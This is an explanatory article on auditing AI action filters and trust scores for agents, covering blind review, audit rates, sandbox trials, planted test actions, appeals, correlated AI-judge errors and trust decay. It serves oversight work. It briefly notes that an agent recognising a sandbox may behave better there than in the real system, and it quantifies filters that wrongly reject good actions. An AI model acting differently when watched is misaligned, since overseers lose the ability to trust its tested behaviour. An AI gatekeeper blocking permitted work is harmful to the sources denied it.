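An operator can draw stored rejections at random and ask reviewers to judge each one. If reviewers check 100 rejections and find two mistakes, the filter's true error rate among rejections is plausibly about 0.2 to 7 percent. For a filter that has rejected 10,000 actions, that would mean about 20 to 700 good actions were rejected. If reviewers check 1,000 rejections and find 20 mistakes, the range narrows to about 1.2 to 3.1 percent.

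A filter can do serious harm to good sources even when a small share of its rejections are mistakes. If 2 percent of 10,000 rejections are mistakes, the filter has stopped 200 good actions. If it accepted only 800 good actions in the same period, it stopped one good action in five.

The reviewer should not see the source's name, its trust score or the filter's ruling, which may sway people as old labels swayed GPT-4.1. Reviewers who receive only rejections know the filter's ruling on each one, so the operator should mix in some accepted actions. But the reviewer needs to know the agent's task and permissions to tell a legitimate request for a stored password from a theft.

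Blind review assumes that the reviewer can recognise a good action without seeing its effects. People often disagree about such judgments. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) found that decisions to allow or suppress an item based on one person's rating differed from those based on the whole population of raters in 30 percent of cases.

Even much smaller reviewer errors can distort an audit. Suppose 2 percent of rejections are mistakes and the reviewer misjudges 5 percent of both good and bad actions. Out of 100 rejections, the reviewer will on average recognise 1.9 of the 2 good actions and mistake 4.9 of the 98 bad ones for good. The estimated error rate is then 6.8 percent, more than three times the true rate. A second blind reviewer could check the apparent mistakes and a sample of the actions the first reviewer considered bad.

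### Too few checks for one source

Random audits, like random releases, often miss a particular source entirely. If a source has 20 rejections and the audit rate is 1 percent, there is an 82 percent chance that none of them is audited. A 90 percent chance of auditing at least one would require a rate of about 11 percent.

One remedy is to pool similar sources. Five hundred newcomers with 20 rejections each have 10,000 in total, so a 1 percent audit yields about 100 checks. Suppose 20 percent of the checked actions were good. A newcomer with ten accepted actions, all good, and 20 rejections would score 11/32, or 0.34, under verdict feedback. If the operator applies the audited rate to this newcomer, counting four of the 20 rejections as good and 16 as bad, the score rises to 15/32, or 0.47.

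Pooling assumes that the newcomers resemble one another. If the filter misreads one newcomer's style and rejects 20 good actions, the pooled estimate will still count 16 of them as bad. The operator should therefore give pooled estimates less weight than checks of the source's own actions.

The operator could also audit 25 percent of rejections from sources close to lock-out, but only 1 percent of other rejections. The chance of auditing none of the 20 rejections from a source close to lock-out then falls to 0.3 percent. If 40 sources are close to lock-out, this adds about 200 checks. Propensity weighting can correct for the different rates.

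### Sandbox trials, planted actions and appeals

Some actions are easier to judge by running them in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, as Elastic does with some bug reports. The value of a trial depends on how closely the copy resembles the real system. For example, a command that empties a folder looks harmless if the copy lacks the customer files stored in the real folder.

Actions whose danger depends on what the agent does next are also hard to test in a sandbox. Fetching a password has the same immediate effect whether the agent needs it for its task or will misuse it. To find out, the operator would have to let the agent continue inside the sandbox and watch how it uses the password. But an agent that recognises the sandbox might behave better there than in the real system.

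The operator can test the filter rather than the source by planting actions that it knows to be safe or harmful and counting the filter's mistakes. Submitting the same actions from test accounts with different trust scores can isolate the effect of the score. Suppose the filter rejects 10 of 200 safe actions from an account with a score of 0.8, and 40 of the same 200 from an account with a score of 0.26. The lower score accounts for the 30 additional false rejections, provided that the filter's rulings are otherwise consistent.

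The results apply only to actions like the planted ones. Operators tend to plant clear cases because they know the answers, but a filter probably makes most of its mistakes on unclear ones. The results also don't measure the quality of real sources, so they should not count toward those sources' scores.

An operator can also plant known cases among the actions that human reviewers check. If these show that a reviewer misjudges 5 percent of both good and bad actions, the operator can correct the earlier audit. Of the 6.8 percent of rejections that the reviewer considered good, the correction gives

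(0.068 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.02,

which is the true rate. With only 100 checks, though, the corrected estimate would still be very imprecise.

Appeals are less of a burden on the operator, and each one that a careful reviewer upholds reveals a real error. But they are a biased sample, like researchers' objections on HackerOne.

Suppose a filter wrongly rejects 100 actions from established sources and 100 from newcomers. Established sources appeal half of their rejections, but newcomers appeal only 5 percent of theirs. If every appeal succeeds, the operator sees 55 errors, and 50 of them (91 percent) affected established sources. The operator might conclude that the filter treats newcomers well, although the filter made just as many mistakes about them.

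Blind review can show how many wrong rejections are never appealed. If a random audit finds 20 wrong rejections and sources had appealed only four of them, appeals reveal about one error in five. The operator should correct the score of a source that wins an appeal. But if the operator counts every other rejected item as bad, a source's score will partly measure its willingness to appeal.

### Agreement between AI judges

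A second AI judge can check far more rejections than people can, but it may make the same mistakes as the filter. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models, all of them now old. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

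Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Buying the best model from each of two competitors therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

Kim and colleagues' percentages don't transfer directly to yes-or-no rulings, because two judges that are both wrong about such a ruling always agree. What matters is how often they are wrong about the same action. Suppose each judge is right about 90 of 100 actions:

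| | Errors independent | Half of each judge's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 85 |
| Judges disagree | 18 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 5 |
| Agreed rulings that are wrong | 1.2% | 5.6% |

When the two judges share errors, a ruling they agree on is almost five times as likely to be wrong. They also agree more often, 90 percent of the time instead of 82, so an operator who takes agreement as a sign of quality would prefer the less reliable pair. The operator can measure how many errors the judges share only by checking their rulings on actions whose correct answers are known independently.

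When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade other models' answers, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it shared with them. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. A weak second judge could therefore make a good filter look worse than it is.

Correlated errors can also lead several gatekeepers to reject the same source. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 percent if every ranking had been random and independent. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but the result suggests that a source rejected by one AI gatekeeper may be rejected by others too, even if the gatekeepers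 share no trust scores.

Adding a third judge and taking a majority vote can discard useful information. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined a panel of three AI judges that assessed factual claims and could answer that the evidence conflicted. In 27 cases where the evidence did conflict, the panel still ruled that the claim was supported or refuted. The judges were unanimous in 14 of these cases, so comparing their votes would not have revealed the mistake. In the other 13, one judge had declined to take a side, and the majority overruled it. An operator who sent every split vote to a person could have caught those 13.

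### Estimating whether a ruling was correct

Privacy rules sometimes forbid anyone from reading a filter's inputs, which rules out blind human review. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tests models that learn from public examples with known answers to predict whether a filter's ruling on such an input is correct. To simulate a move to unfamiliar traffic, the researchers used 13 datasets and tested each model on one it had not learned from.

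Faulkner and colleagues tested three filters whose rulings were correct 58, 68 and 69 percent of the time on average. With ten examples in its prompt, GPT-5.4, now an older model, correctly predicted whether the rulings were right in up to 84, 79 and 83 percent of cases, respectively. For a yes-or-no ruling, predicting that a rejection is wrong is the same as judging the item to be good, so this method is another second judge and can share the filter's errors. Faulkner and colleagues also found that several of their prediction models shared some failures.

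The averages are a poor guide to how well the method detects false rejections. The filters missed between 46 and 59 percent of harmful inputs but rejected only 6 to 10 percent of safe ones, so most of their errors were probably false acceptances.

An operator also cannot use the method to measure a filter's overall accuracy. Some of the prediction models estimated the probability that each ruling was correct, but even the best model's estimates differed from the actual accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues conclude that the method is better at ranking rulings. The best rankings identified a group of 24 to 36 percent of a filter's rulings in which at most 10 percent were wrong.

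If people are allowed to read at least some inputs, an operator could use such a ranking to decide which rejections to check more often. The operator would still need to check some of the highly ranked rejections at random, because the filter and the prediction model may both be wrong about them.

### Trust scores based on outside checks

The shared-memory software of Jlassi and colleagues, which changes its trust in an agent only after outside adjudication, uses a cautious score for high-stakes decisions. It replaces the share of correct claims with the lower end of the Wilson interval. If an agent has been correct in a share p of n checked cases, this is

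[p + z²/(2n) − z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96, the value for 95 percent confidence. An agent that was correct in 9 of 10 cases gets 0.60, and one that was correct in 90 of 100 gets 0.83.

For a source with n good items and no bad ones, the formula reduces to n/(n + 3.84). The source needs 35 good items in a row to reach 0.9, compared with eight under the beta formula, so it loses more by abandoning a good reputation.

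The Wilson bound is especially low for newcomers, at only 0.21 after one correct item out of one. The design gives an agent without a record a neutral score of 0.5, so an operator who switched to the bound after the first check would lower the agent's score even though its item was correct. The operator could avoid this by applying the bound from the start, but newcomers would then begin at zero and depend on audits to gain any trust.

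Jlassi and colleagues compared their software, which can leave a conflict undecided, with the simple rule that the latest claim replaces the earlier one. On 495 questions answered from web sources, the software replaced or passed over a correct answer in 3.9 percent of the cases it decided, compared with 12.2 percent for the simple rule. But it decided only 21 percent of cases, while the simple rule decided 89 percent. On synthetic data, the error rate fell from 23.3 to 12.7 percent. On real rumours, accuracy rose slightly, but the gain could have been due to chance.

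On the synthetic data, trust scores raised the share of correct decisions to 69 percent, from 63 percent when every agent had a fixed score of 0.5. None of the tests followed an agent that lost trust and tried to regain it, so they don't show whether the design prevents lock-out.

### Does decay end lock-out?

To prevent permanent distrust, the design moves trust scores toward 0.5 over time, with a half-life of 30 days. If a gatekeeper used this rule with a threshold of 0.4, a source with a score of 0.1 would reach the threshold after 60 days. If the threshold were above 0.5, decay alone would never raise the source's score enough.

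A source that reaches the bar may soon be locked out again. The published formula moves the score toward 0.5 but doesn't change the underlying counts. Suppose the source's score of 0.1 came from one good action in ten. After 60 days the gatekeeper accepts another action, and it is good. If the gatekeeper then recalculates the score from the counts, the result is 2/11, or 0.18, and the source is locked out for another 50 days. The source needs five good actions in a row before its score stays at the bar, and the waits add up to about 194 days. Even a source whose actions are good 80 percent of the time has only a one in three chance of sending five good ones in a row.

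If the counts also halved every 30 days, a record of one good and nine bad actions would shrink to 0.25 and 2.25 after 60 days. Two good actions would then raise the score to 0.5. But a malicious source would also get another chance every two months, and someone with many accounts could get one every day.

Decay can also make a good source lose its standing. A score of 0.95 drops below 0.9 after about five days without new evidence, so an agent that its owner uses once a week would often fall below a 0.9 threshold despite an excellent record.

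A filter for dangerous actions should therefore not let an action run just because time has passed. When a source's score has decayed to the bar, the operator can send its next action to a person instead of letting it run. The operator can also check the source's stored rejections right away. If five are drawn at random and all turn out to be good, the record in the example rises from one good action in ten to six in fifteen, and the score reaches 0.4 the same day.
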